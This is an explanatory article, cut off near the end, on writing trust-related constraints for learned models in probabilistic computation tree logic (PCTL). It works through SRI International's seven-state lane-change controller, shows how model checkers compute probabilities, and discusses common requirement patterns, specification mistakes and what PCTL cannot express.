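# Trust-related constraints on learned models, written in probabilistic temporal logic

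## What is a trust-related constraint, and how is it checked?

A trust-related constraint is a reliability or correctness requirement that a model learned from data must meet before anyone uses it. For example, a model that decides what a car does behind a slow truck might have to make the car change lanes or slow down with probability above 0.99. To check the constraint automatically, an engineer writes it as a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) and represents the learned model as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. A program called a model checker then computes whether the model satisfies the formula.

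The term "trust-related constraint" comes from *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model* (US 10,902,349), a patent granted in January 2021 and held by the research institute SRI International. The patent defines it broadly as "any property/feature/parameter that must meet a certain guarantee level, reliability, or correctness". Its examples include a robot arm that must not come within five metres of a human operator during any phase of an autonomous operation, and a car that must not run off the road or hit other cars that hold their heading and speed. The definition doesn't mention logic, but a later claim narrows the constraint to temporal logic, which is used to describe the order of events, and the detailed description develops the case of PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic.

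*Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, 2016) introduced the scheme of training a model, checking it against a PCTL formula, and changing the model or its training data if the check fails. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to models that include a choice between actions. Checking Markov models against temporal logic was already established practice, and the 2016 paper cites earlier researchers who had verified PCTL properties of models of human drivers. The paper's contribution, as far as its authors knew, was to be the first to build temporal-logic constraints into machine-learning models.

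A trust-related constraint applies to the model itself, before the controller runs. The inventors contrast this with a wrapper, which is software that monitors a running controller and corrects it when it is about to break a rule. They argue that wrappers generally require a lot of computation at run time, may add delay, and may force wider safety margins than the task needs.

### States, probabilities and choices

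A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another at each step. The probabilities out of each state add up to one and depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. The SRI papers define a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) as a tuple M = (S, s₀, P, L), where S is the finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, P is the table of transition probabilities, and L is a function that gives each state its labels.

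A label, or atomic proposition, is a basic statement that is true or false in a state, such as "collision". A formula can refer to the system only through labels. If no label records how close the car is to the truck, no constraint on the model can refer to that distance.

A run, called a path in the papers, is a sequence of states. The probability of any finite part of a run is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that part.

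The running example in the 2016 paper is a seven-state controller for a car that has come up behind a slow-moving vehicle.

| State | Meaning | Labels | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Initial state | keepSpeed, keepLane | S1 0.49; S2 0.49; S3 0.02 |
| S1 | Moving to left lane | keepSpeed, changingLane | S5 0.89; S4 0.10; S3 0.01 |
| S2 | Moving to right lane | keepSpeed, changingLane | S6 0.78; S4 0.20; S3 0.02 |
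| S3 | Same lane, same speed | keepSpeed, keepLane | S4 0.90; S3 0.10 |
| S4 | Same lane, reduced speed | reducedSpeed, keepLane | final |
| S5 | Moved to left lane | changedLane | final |
| S6 | Moved to right lane | changedLane | final |

A final state leads only back to itself. Ghosh and colleagues learned the transition probabilities from simulated car traces by maximum likelihood, which for a Markov chain means counting transitions. The estimated probability of moving from S1 to S5 is the number of traces that make that move divided by the number that leave S1.

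The states and labels in the table are those of the paper. The probabilities are a reconstruction, and they remain unchecked against the paper's own diagram. The evidence for them is good but indirect. The paper gives the probability that the car eventually slows down as a polynomial in two adjustable numbers, p and q, which serve to repair the model:

0.0001 × (−20000qp + 16700p + 9800q + 1817)

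Suppose p shifts probability to S3 from each of the two lane changes at S0, and q shifts probability from completing each lane change to slowing down. The table then yields all four coefficients of this polynomial exactly.

The training data do not fully match the table. Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy (2017), in the patent application published under the same title as the patent, list eight short traces with a weight for each. Five of the weights equal 200 times the trace's probability in the table. The trace S0, S1, S4 has a printed weight of 98 where the table implies 9.8, and the two traces that go straight from S0 to S3 have weights of 1.8 and 0.2 where it implies 3.6 and 0.4. The printed weights give a probability of slowing down of about 0.43, while the polynomial gives 0.1817 with p and q at zero. The mismatched weights look like misprints, since the corrected weights also add up to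 exactly 200.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and the chosen action sets the probabilities of the next step. Křetínský (2021) defines an MDP using a function P(s, α, s′), which gives the probability of arriving in s′ after action α in state s. For a given s and α, these probabilities sum to one over all s′ if α is available in s, and are all zero if it is not.

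A model can also include choices that the system under study does not make. The course notes for PRISM, a widely used model checker, treat the moves of an unknown adversary attacking a security protocol as choices, along with the delay of a message when the designer knows only its lower and upper limits. The model assigns no probabilities in either case because none are known.

A policy, also called a scheduler, strategy or adversary, is a rule that chooses the action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only the probabilistic transitions remain, which form an ordinary Markov chain called the induced chain. If the policy σ picks action σ(s) in state s, the induced chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, σ(s), s′).

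The lane-change chain becomes an MDP if S0 is given three actions, "left", "right" and "stay", which lead with certainty to S1, S2 and S3 respectively, and everything else stays the same. The policy "always left" induces a chain in which S0 goes to S1 with probability 1. A policy that chooses left, right and stay at random with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 induces the chain in the table. So a learned chain of this sort already includes a policy, in this case the simulated drivers' policy averaged over the traces. The 2018 definition of an MDP also includes a reward function, which matters for training a policy but does not affect the probabilities calculated below.

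### The logic

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced PCTL in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). It modifies an older logic, computation tree logic, which is used to check whether all runs from a state have some property, or whether at least one does. Pranger (2023), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, uses a communication protocol to show why such checks are poorly suited to random systems. If the channel can lose the message at each attempt, then not every run delivers it, because there is a run on which the channel loses it forever. That run has probability zero. An engineer would rather know the probability that the message arrives, perhaps within n steps. PCTL therefore replaces "all runs" and "some run" with a bound on a probability.

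The grammar is short:

```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P~b [ψ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤h φ
```

Here a is any label, ~ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥, b is a probability bound from 0 to 1, and h is a whole number of steps. The formulas φ are true or false in a state. The path formulas ψ are true or false of a run and can occur only inside the P operator. The SRI papers write Pr instead of P.

A state s satisfies P~b [ψ] when the total probability of the runs that start in s and have the property ψ meets the bound ~b. The bound applies to the whole set of runs, since on any single run the car either changes lane or does not.

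The path formula X φ, read "next", is true of a run whose second state satisfies φ. From S0, the formula X changingLane has probability 0.98, because the controller begins a lane change to each side with probability 0.49. The formula φ₁ U φ₂, read "until", is true of a run that reaches a state satisfying φ₂, with φ₁ true in every state before it. From S0, keepLane U reducedSpeed has probability 0.02, because a car that starts to change lane immediately loses the label keepLane, so only runs through S3 satisfy the formula. Bounded until, φ₁ U≤h φ₂, also requires the run to reach a state satisfying φ₂ within h steps.

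The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F φ, stands for true U φ, and F≤h φ adds a limit of h steps. "Always", G φ, is true of a run if every state satisfies φ, meaning the run never reaches a state where φ is false. PCTL has no negation of path formulas, so P≥b [G φ] is written as P≤1−b [F ¬φ]. For example, "with probability at least 0.8, the car never slows down" becomes "with probability at most 0.2, the car eventually slows down". The lane-change chain satisfies this requirement because its probability of slowing down is 0.1817.

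The lane-change constraint itself, in this notation, is

P>0.99 [F (changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed)]

where ∨ means "or". Because a formula beginning with P is true or false in a state, it can stand wherever a label can, and so formulas nest. Take

P≥0.98 [X P>0.99 [F≤2 (changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed)]]

The inner formula holds in states from which the car changes lane or slows within two steps with probability above 0.99. The outer formula requires the next state to be one of these with probability at least 0.98. In the lane-change chain, S1 and S2 satisfy the inner formula, with probabilities 0.999 and 0.998. S3 does not, because its probability is exactly 0.99 and the bound is strict. The next state after S0 is S1 or S2 with probability 0.98, exactly the minimum required, so S0 satisfies the whole formula.

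Model checkers also accept the query P=? [ψ], which replaces the outermost bound and returns the probability itself. This is usually useful because models with probabilities of 0.9901 and 0.99999 can pass the same constraint. According to its manual, PRISM's property language incorporates PCTL and other probabilistic logics, and also covers costs and rewards.

In an MDP, the probability that ψ holds depends on the policy, so the usual convention is that a state satisfies P~b [ψ] if the bound holds under every policy. The corresponding queries return the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies.

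### The calculation

Verification researchers write M ⊨ φ to mean that the model M satisfies the property φ. For learned models, *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) proposes D, M ⊨ P, where P is the property and D is both the data used to build the model and the unseen data on which it has to work. The SRI papers keep the older form. In their scheme, data determine M, and the check then involves only M.

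A model checker works through the formula from the innermost part outwards, marking the states that satisfy each part. It looks up labels directly. For "not" it takes the complement of a set of states, and for "and" it takes the overlap of two sets. For X φ it adds up, in each state, the probabilities of moving to a state already marked φ, and compares the sum with the bound. The until operator requires the most computation.

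To find the probability of φ₁ U φ₂ from every state, the checker begins with a search through the graph of possible moves, in which the exact probabilities play no part. States that cannot reach φ₂ by way of φ₁ states get the value 0. States that are certain to reach it get the value 1. For each remaining state s the checker writes down a linear equation,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

with the sum running over all next states s′: the probability of success from here is the average of the probabilities of success from wherever one lands next. It then solves the equations together.

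The search saves time and is needed for a correct answer. A final state such as S5 leads only to itself, so its equation would be x(S5) = x(S5), which every number satisfies. The search instead sets x(S5) to 0 or 1.

Loops are the reason for using equations instead of adding up runs. A well-known algorithm by Knuth and Yao imitates a six-sided die with a fair coin, moving from state to state at each flip and sometimes returning to an earlier state. Because of these cycles, as Katoen remarks, it is far from obvious that each face comes up with probability 1/6. There are infinitely many runs that end in a six. The course notes of PRISM settle the matter with three equations, in which state 0 is the start and states 2 and 6 form the loop:

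x₀ = ½·x₂
x₂ = ½·x₆
x₆ = ½·x₂ + ½·1

Substituting the third equation into the second gives x₂ = ¼·x₂ + ¼, so x₂ = 1/3. Then x₆ = 2/3 and x₀ = 1/6.

The same method gives the probability that the car eventually slows down. The search assigns 1 to S4, where the car has slowed, and 0 to S5 and S6, from which it never will. It assigns 1 to S3 as well, because the only way out of S3 leads to S4. What remains is

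x₁ = 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11
x₂ = 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22
x₀ = 0.49 × 0.11 + 0.49 × 0.22 + 0.02 = 0.1817

which is the constant term of the published polynomial. Ghosh and colleagues tested the chain against two constraints on slowing down, P>0.8 [F reducedSpeed] and P<0.1 [F reducedSpeed]. It fails both, and they used the failures to demonstrate repair.

Checking the lane-change constraint requires only a graph search, with no arithmetic. Every state has a route to S4, S5 or S6, and a run cannot end anywhere else, so the search assigns probability 1 to S0. The chain therefore satisfies the constraint, as the paper reports.

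That pass is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which moves are possible and not on how likely they are. Almost any training data would have given the same result. If the traces had shown the car staying in S3 with probability 0.999 at each step instead of 0.1, a car in S3 would stay behind the truck at unchanged speed for a thousand steps on average, and the constraint would still hold with probability 1. Ghosh and colleagues seem to have been aware of this problem, since they remark in the 2018 paper that a real controller would use time-bounded versions of such properties.

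Bounded until is in fact the easier case. The checker starts with the value 1 in states that satisfy the target and 0 in all others, which is the probability of success within zero steps. To get from k steps to k + 1 it replaces each state's value by the average of the old values of its next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. States that satisfy the target keep the value 1, and states that satisfy neither side of the until keep the value 0. After h rounds it stops. For F≤h (changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed) the rounds give these probabilities:

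| Steps allowed | From S3 | From S2 | From S1 | From S0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.9833 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9983 |

For instance, the entry for S0 at two steps comes from the row above it: 0.49 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.9833. At three steps, it is 0.49 × 0.999 + 0.49 × 0.998 + 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9983.

With the bound at 0.99, the chain fails if the car has two steps to react and passes if it has three. Here the result depends on the learned probabilities. In the variant where the car stays in S3 with probability 0.999, the figure for three steps drops to about 0.965 and the constraint fails. The choice of h matters at least as much as the choice of 0.99. PCTL counts steps, and the chain doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so the designer has to specify that before h corresponds to a reaction time on the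 road.

The calculation also treats every entry in the transition table as exact. Badings (2025) points out that classical algorithms often rely on a precise model in this way, while the transition probabilities of complex systems are themselves uncertain. This includes probabilities estimated from traces. The 0.9983 can be calculated to any precision for the chain, but its accuracy for the car is limited by the counts used to estimate the transition probabilities.

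For an MDP the checker computes the extremes over all policies. In each state it takes the average for every available action and keeps the smallest, or the largest if it wants the maximum:

x(s) = min over α of Σ P(s, α, s′) · x(s′)

Every policy meets the bound if the least favourable one does, so a checker computes the minimum value over all policies for a constraint with > or ≥, and the maximum for one with < or ≤. In practice, checkers either update the values repeatedly until they settle or solve a linear programme.

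In the version of the lane-change model where S0 offers "left", "right" and "stay", the probability of eventually slowing down is 0.11 after "left", 0.22 after "right" and 1 after "stay". The learned chain's 0.1817 lies between the minimum of 0.11 and the maximum of 1, as any mixture of the three actions must. The probability of changing lane or slowing within two steps is 0.99, 0.98 and 0.9 for the same three actions. No policy satisfies the constraint with the bound "> 0.99", though "left" would satisfy it with "≥ 0.99". A program that rounds its numbers could get such a close case wrong. With three steps, "left" and "right" pass at 0.999 and 0.998, but "stay" gives exactly 0.99, so the MDP as a whole still fails. It passes at four steps, where the worst action gives 0.999.

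There are infinitely many policies, since a policy may depend on everything that has happened so far or choose at random, but the checker does not have to examine them all. For simple properties such as reaching a given set of states, it is enough to consider policies that fix one action per state and ignore the past (TU Graz, 2022). For a bounded until, the best action may also depend on how many steps are left, so the round-by-round calculation chooses again in every round.

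*Markov decision processes* (Kwiatkowska, 2014) distinguishes verification from strategy synthesis, which can use the same calculation. Verification establishes that a bound holds whichever actions are chosen. Synthesis keeps the action that attained the minimum or maximum in each state, producing a policy that an engineer can use. A report that an MDP "meets" a constraint may therefore mean that every policy meets it or that at least one does.

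Checking a formula takes little computation by the standards of verification. The checker makes one pass for each part of the formula, so the time grows in proportion to the formula's length. A bounded until takes h rounds, each of which visits every possible move once. An unbounded until requires solving a linear system with at most one unknown per state. Ordinary elimination does this in time proportional to the cube of the number of states, and iterative methods take less time when most entries are zero. For MDPs, solving the linear programme also takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

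Checking is difficult when a model has many states. A system described by 20 yes-or-no variables can have about a million states, and one described by 40 can have about a trillion. Ghosh and colleagues avoided methods that merge the model and the formula into one larger model because merging often increases the number of states exponentially. Their car controller has seven states, few enough to check by hand, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a controller of realistic size.

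## Which requirements can PCTL express?

PCTL can express most of the requirements that engineers commonly set for a controller, including limits on the risk of an accident, deadlines, the order of events and recovery from faults. Each requirement takes about one line, but a slightly different line is often a valid formula with another meaning. A model checker does not warn of the mistake, since it evaluates whatever formula it receives. Specialists make such mistakes too. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added probabilities to FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. Although they were experienced with formal logics, their automated tests caught errors in the formulas that their algorithm generated.

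### Avoiding dangers and reaching goals

The simplest requirement limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state. "The probability that the car ever collides is at most 0.001" becomes

P≤0.001 [F collision]

In the equivalent form with "always", P≥0.999 [G ¬collision], the "not" has to come directly before the label. With the "not" at the front, ¬P≥0.999 [F collision] means only that the probability of a collision is below 0.999, so a car that collides on nine runs out of ten satisfies it.

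A system that runs for a long time usually needs a limit for a set period. "The probability that the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps is at most 0.05" becomes

P≤0.05 [F≤200 empty]

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, checked a neural-network policy that orders platelets, a blood component that expires after about five days, on an MDP of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 2.9%, which is below the 5% limit. Gross also states the question in words, without a time limit, asking whether the policy reaches a stockout with a probability of less than 5%. The literal translation is P<0.05 [F empty], which the policy would almost certainly fail. If the risk is about the same in every stretch of 200 steps, the probability of a stockout passes 5% after roughly 350 steps, reaches about 25% after 2,000, and keeps rising towards 1.

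Limiting the risk of each step can still allow a high risk over many steps, so a longer period needs its own limit. If every state satisfies P≤0.001 [X collision], the probability of a collision over 1,000 steps can be as high as 63%.

For a goal, the bound points the other way. "The robot delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.95" becomes

P≥0.95 [F delivered]

Like the lane-change constraint, this formula sets no deadline. It also holds if the system reaches the goal and then leaves it. For example, a robot that has to return to its charger and stay there satisfies F docked even if it docks for a single step. To require the robot to stay, the engineer can write P≥0.95 [F P≥1 [G docked]], which means that with probability at least 0.95 the robot reaches a state from which it is certain to remain docked.

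Often there is a danger on the way to the goal. "With probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches the exit without first entering the flooded area" uses until:

P≥0.95 [¬flooded U exit]

Splitting this into two constraints, P≥0.95 [F exit] and P≤0.05 [F flooded], would guarantee only a probability of 0.90 that the robot reaches the exit dry, because the runs that miss the exit and the runs that enter the water may be different runs. In the until formula, the left-hand side only has to hold before the robot arrives, so reaching an exit that is under water still counts as a success. Writing the goal as exit ∧ ¬flooded rules this out.

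### Deadlines, order and recovery

Many requirements have the form "whenever this happens, that must follow". They use an arrow: a → b, read "a implies b", is false only in states where a holds and b does not. One example comes from the aerospace company RTX, which worked with Mavridou and colleagues on an aircraft perception system that combines traditional and learned sensors. Whenever another vehicle or aircraft intrudes on the runway, the system has to detect it within 10 time units with probability above 0.9999. In PCTL this is

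P≥1 [G (incursion → P>0.9999 [F≤10 detected])]

The outer part means that, with probability 1, the implication holds in every state the system passes through. The inner part sets the detection probability from each state with an incursion.

If the engineer moves the bound to the front and writes P>0.9999 [G (incursion → F≤10 detected)], it applies to whole runs, including those without an incursion. If an incursion occurs on one run in 20,000, a detector that never works satisfies the bracketed formula with probability 0.99995, which is enough to meet the bound. Mavridou and colleagues call this danger vacuous satisfaction, and it is one reason FRET attaches the probability to the response rather than to the whole requirement.

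Engineers can also make two smaller mistakes about timing. "Within 10 steps" includes the present step, so if an old alarm is still on when a new incursion begins, the system meets its deadline immediately. "Whenever" can also make a requirement stronger than the engineer intends. Another RTX requirement is that when the detector becomes accurate, it must remain accurate for 10 time units. A 20-step spell of accuracy meets this requirement. If the engineer instead writes "whenever the detector is accurate", the last ten steps of that spell violate the requirement, because fewer than ten accurate steps follow each of them.

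Requirements on the order of events also use until. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, give the example that authentication must precede data access, a rule that a plan written by a language model may break. "The probability of access before authentication is below 0.01" becomes

P<0.01 [¬auth U access]

The obvious positive version, P>0.99 [¬access U auth], has a different meaning. It counts a visitor who never logs in and never accesses the data as a violation, because auth never becomes true. The positive version needs "weak until", written W, which also accepts runs where the left-hand side, ¬access, stays true forever. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online reference for engineers, uses weak until in some of its formulas because it often makes them easier to understand.

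People easily confuse until (U) with weak until. PRISM's manual page *Property Specification* illustrates weak until with a formula that contains U, evidently by mistake. One of the errors Mavridou and colleagues found in their own formulas was similar. They had used an operator that imposes no constraint if a mode of operation never ends, when they needed one that keeps the constraint in force.

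The PCTL formula for access also counts a run as access before authentication if both first become true in the same state. If it is acceptable for the system to handle both in one step, the right-hand side should be access ∧ ¬auth.

The probability bound in a PCTL formula needs as much care as the operators. In a published RTX requirement on detecting an incursion before the aircraft gets too close, the English text gives a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the formula uses 0.9999. A model checker would also have accepted 0.0099, which is 0.99% written as a decimal.

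Recovery after a fault takes two nested bounds. "With probability at least 0.99, the system never has a fault from which its chance of returning to normal within five steps is below 0.95" becomes

P≥0.99 [G (fault → P≥0.95 [F≤5 normal])]

The inner part of the formula is either true or false in each state, so the product of the two numbers, about 94%, is not the share of runs that recover. Suppose half of all runs contain one fault, and the system returns to normal in time with probability 0.94. Only 3% of runs then contain a fault that lasts too long, but the constraint fails by a wide margin, with an outer probability of 0.5, because every fault state falls just short of the inner bound. If the chance of recovery rises to 0.95, the outer probability jumps to 1. An engineer who cares about the share of runs with a lasting fault should limit that share directly, for instance by adding a label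 for faults that have lasted more than five steps.

### Costs and groups of starting states

PCTL as Hansson and Jonsson defined it has no way to limit an average. PRISM and other model checkers add an operator R for this purpose. The engineer assigns a number, called a reward or a cost, to states or transitions, and R limits its expected total. With a cost of 1 for every step, "on average the car takes at most three steps to change lane or slow down" becomes

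R≤3 [F (changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed)]

The lane-change chain satisfies this, with an expected value of about 2.02 steps. If the engineer leaves out "or slow down", the expected value becomes infinite. Most cars in the model still change lane after two steps, but about 18% slow down and never do, and PRISM defines the expected value as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. An infinite result therefore means that the system may miss the goal, and doesn't measure how quickly the system reaches the goal when it succeeds.

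A limit on expected cost can also allow rare disasters. A cost of 1 on every run has the same expected value as a cost of 1,000 on one run in a thousand and 0 on the rest, so a cost limit usually needs to be paired with a limit on the probability of disaster.

The rewards in a PCTL formula don't have to be the ones used to train the policy, and PRISM allows several sets of rewards in one model. Gross trained the platelet policy with penalties that weighed shortages five times as heavily as wastage, then separately asked how many steps pass, on average, before the trained policy first orders 14 units.

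The last common type sets a separate bound for each group of starting states. Gross mentions the danger that a learned policy might order too little on certain days of the week. "Whichever day the model starts on, the probability of running out within five steps is at most 0.01" becomes

(monday → P≤0.01 [F≤5 empty]) ∧ (tuesday → P≤0.01 [F≤5 empty]) ∧ …

with one part for each day, required in every starting state. The bounds can differ if some days justify a stricter limit.

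It is easy to build a model in which the formula no longer expresses this requirement. If the model has a single initial state that picks the day at random, a formula checked there limits only the average risk over the week. Suppose the risk is 0.005 on six days and 0.03 on the seventh. The average is about 0.0086, which is below the limit of 0.01, so the model passes even though one day has three times the permitted risk. PRISM lets the user specify which states a result refers to, so the engineer can get a separate result for each day.

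### Safety and liveness

Verification researchers divide requirements on runs into safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a car that should eventually cross a four-way intersection.

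SRI International's 2016 and 2018 papers call the lane-change property, F (changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed), a safety property, but its patent calls it a liveness property. The patent is right because no finite run violates the property. However long the car has stayed behind the truck, it could still slow down at the next step. Ghosh and colleagues may have been using "safety" in its everyday sense, since a car that fails to react could crash.

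The patent suggests time-bounded variants of "such a liveness property", but the time limit makes them safety properties. If a car has not reacted after three steps, it has violated F≤3 (changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed), whatever it does later.

A formula with F can express a safety property rather than a liveness property if the event is unwanted. For example, P<0.1 [F reducedSpeed] is a safety property because it limits the probability that the car ever slows down. An until formula usually combines safety and liveness. In ¬flooded U exit, staying dry on the way is the safety part and eventually reaching the exit is the liveness part.

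Someone testing a model by simulation can estimate the probability that the car reacts within three steps by running simulations of three steps each. But to estimate the probability that it ever reacts, the tester has to stop each simulation at some point, and the runs in which the car has not yet reacted remain undecided.

### Which requirements are most common?

Researchers have collected requirements from publications and industry and sorted them into patterns, which are formula templates with gaps for labels and numbers. The practice began with temporal logic without probabilities. According to *Events in Property Patterns*, the researchers who proposed the original patterns analysed more than 500 properties and found that over 90% fitted one of these patterns.

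Grunske (2008), in *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties*, catalogued patterns for probabilistic requirements after surveying 152 properties from academic examples and 48 from real avionic, defence and automotive systems. The catalogue, ProProST, has eight patterns and a structured English grammar for filling them in. Autili, Grunske and colleagues (2015), in *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns*, merged the known catalogues, added 40 new or extended patterns, and built a tool that turns a chosen pattern into a formula.

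Mavridou and colleagues counted how often each form occurs. They gathered 391 requirements: 133 from Grunske's survey, 199 from papers that cite it, 38 from a public benchmark for model checkers, and 21 from RTX. FRET could express 334 of them, and five forms accounted for 69.8% of those.

| Form | Requirement | Number | Share of 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P~b [F≤h a] | An event occurs within a time limit | 84 | 25.1% |
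| P~b [F a] | An event ever occurs | 70 | 21.0% |
| When c becomes true, P~b [F≤h a] | A response follows a trigger within a time limit | 39 | 11.7% |
| P~b [a U c] | One condition holds until another does | 25 | 7.5% |
| Whenever c is true, P~b [F≤h a] | A response is due within a time limit at every moment the condition holds | 15 | 4.5% |

The table counts wanted and unwanted events together. "An error occurs within an hour with probability below 0.1" and "the job finishes within an hour with probability above 0.9" both belong in the first row, so the table doesn't show how many requirements were about avoiding harm. Time limits are common, appearing in three of the five forms, which cover 138 requirements.

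The true number is higher, because FRET could not express bounded until or time windows that begin later than the present. Mavridou and colleagues had to leave out 46 requirements for one of these reasons. Together, those requirements would have formed the third-largest group in the table. Bounded until is part of PCTL's basic grammar, so PCTL can express many of the 46 even though FRET could not. The researchers classed only four of the 391 requirements as having nested probabilities.

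These frequencies may be a poor guide to what a new project needs. Only three of RTX's 21 requirements fit any of the five common forms. Seven of the 21 applied only in a certain mode of operation, such as automatic take-off, compared with seven of the 313 requirements from other sources. The rarity of modes in the literature surprised RTX's engineers, since control software uses them all the time. Researchers often publish examples to demonstrate a method, and they may prefer requirements that are short and easy to check.

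The count also excludes expected costs and long-run averages, which are important in robotics. In *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2024) analysed 73 research papers and collected 51 quantitative requirements, such as limits on the time a robot takes, the energy it uses and the probability that it fails. They derived 22 patterns from these requirements and could express 20 of 21 further mission requirements with them. Their tool could translate 15 of those 20 into PCTL extended with rewards, so six of the 21 did not become formulas that a model checker could use.

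### What falls outside PCTL

PCTL's main restriction is grammatical. Every temporal operator needs its own P directly in front of it, so a formula cannot give a single probability for a combination of conditions on the same run. "The probability that the car begins a lane change and also slows down at some point is below 0.2" would be

P<0.2 [(F changingLane) ∧ (F reducedSpeed)]

which is not a PCTL formula. In the lane-change chain this probability is 0.1617, and the separate probabilities, 0.98 and 0.1817, don't determine it. Nesting gives a different quantity. The PCTL query P=? [F (changingLane ∧ P≥0.2 [F reducedSpeed])] returns 0.49, the probability of reaching S2, which is the only lane-changing state from which slowing down is at least 20% likely.

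Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows such combinations within a single run, and PCTL* allows them inside the P operator. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) uses the example "99% of the executions answer each request eventually", which in PCTL* is

P≥0.99 [G (request → F response)]

The nearest PCTL formula to requiring at least a 99% chance that all requests in a run are answered is P≥1 [G (request → P≥0.99 [F response])], which applies the 99% threshold to each request separately. If a run contains 100 independent requests, a system that just satisfies this formula answers all of them in only about 37% of runs.

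PCTL's grammar also rules out "infinitely often", because it takes two temporal operators in a row. PRISM's example is P≥1 [G F send], "a message is sent infinitely often with probability 1". On a finite Markov chain, the PCTL formula P≥1 [G P≥1 [F send]] gives the same result, because with probability 1 a run reaches a set of states that it cannot leave and visits each of them infinitely often.

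Requirements that refer to a change, such as "when the aircraft enters take-off mode", compare two consecutive states within one run. FRET produces PCTL* formulas for them. An engineer who wants to stay within PCTL can add a label to the model that is true only in the first state after the change. In general, adding a little memory to the model can make up for what the formula can't express, but it increases the number of states. An LTL checker does something similar automatically when it combines the model with a small machine that tracks the formula. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of merging.

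In an MDP, each of several constraints may be satisfiable on its own even though no single policy satisfies them all. An example is the lane-change model with the actions "left", "right" and "stay", with the extra label "movedRight" on S6. The action "right" satisfies P≥0.7 [F movedRight], with probability 0.78, and "left" satisfies P≤0.15 [F reducedSpeed], with probability 0.11, but no policy satisfies both, even if it chooses at random. Checking separately whether some policy can meet each constraint would miss this conflict, so PRISM has a special query for whether one policy can meet several constraints at once. After training has fixed the policy, ordinary PCTL is enough, because both formulas can be checked on the induced chain.

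Long-run shares of time need another operator, S. The requirement "in the long run, the sensor is broken less than 5% of the time" becomes

S<0.05 [broken]

If a working sensor breaks with probability 0.01 per step and a broken one starts working again with probability 0.5 per step, the sensor is broken about 2% of the time and satisfies the constraint. It eventually breaks with probability 1, so P with F would be useless here. The S operator comes from continuous stochastic logic (CSL), but PRISM also accepts it for discrete-time chains. It suits policies that run indefinitely, such as the one ordering platelets.

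CSL was designed for models in which a move can happen at any moment, not only at fixed steps. Grunske's survey includes the requirement that the probability of a queueing network becoming full between 0.5 and 2 time units from now is below 0.1, which in CSL is P<0.1 [F[0.5,2] full]. An engineer with a discrete-time model would have to choose steps of half a unit or shorter. This is a minor inconvenience for most learned controllers, because they already read their sensors and choose actions at fixed intervals.

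Comparisons matter more, especially when a learned model makes decisions about people. A fairness requirement might be that two applicants who differ only in sex have the same probability of approval. A privacy requirement might be that an observer sees a given output with nearly the same probability whichever patient's record the system used. PCTL compares a probability with a fixed number and cannot compare it with another probability. HyperPCTL can, because its formulas refer to two starting states at once:

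∀s ∀s′ ((woman(s) ∧ man(s′)) → P(F approved(s)) = P(F approved(s′)))

Here s and s′ range over pairs of applicants who are otherwise alike. With only a few groups, a simple alternative is to compute each group's probability with P=? and compare the results outside the logic. PCTL can also guarantee a small difference indirectly, for example by requiring every group's approval probability to lie between 0.40 and 0.45, so that no two groups differ by more than 0.05. But this requirement also rejects a model that treats all groups equally by approving each with probability 0.60.

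The omissions that matter most for learned models concern their inputs. Cameras and distance sensors produce numbers that vary continuously, and PCTL only has labels that are true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with the numbers themselves. In STL, "the car is never closer than 10 metres to the truck for a full two seconds" is

G F[0,2] (distance ≥ 10)

with the window in seconds. STL can also measure by how much a recorded drive met or missed the requirement. With a PCTL label such as "tooClose", a distance of 9.9 metres and a distance of 1 metre are the same. STL on its own judges individual recordings and gives no probabilities, so it can supplement a PCTL check but can't replace it.

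Robustness of a single classification is even less suited to PCTL. It requires that no small change to an image, such as altering each pixel by at most 1%, changes the classifier's answer. This requirement concerns a very large set of possible inputs to one function, with no sequence of steps and no probability, and researchers check it with separate methods for verifying neural networks. SRI's patent introduces the problem with image recognition that wrongly identifies completely unrelated images, but a PCTL constraint cannot address that failure directly. An engineer can include the classifier's error rate in a Markov chain as a transition probability and then check how it affects the car's behavior. However, the error rate has to come from tests on a particular collection of images, and the PCTL check does not show how the classifier behaves on images unlike those.

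## How does a formula become an acceptance condition?

A formula becomes an acceptance condition when a developer commits, before training, not to release a model that fails it. In its patent, SRI International sets out a procedure that amounts to seven steps:

1. An operator or user fixes the constraints, including their probability bounds.
2. The developer trains a model on the available data.
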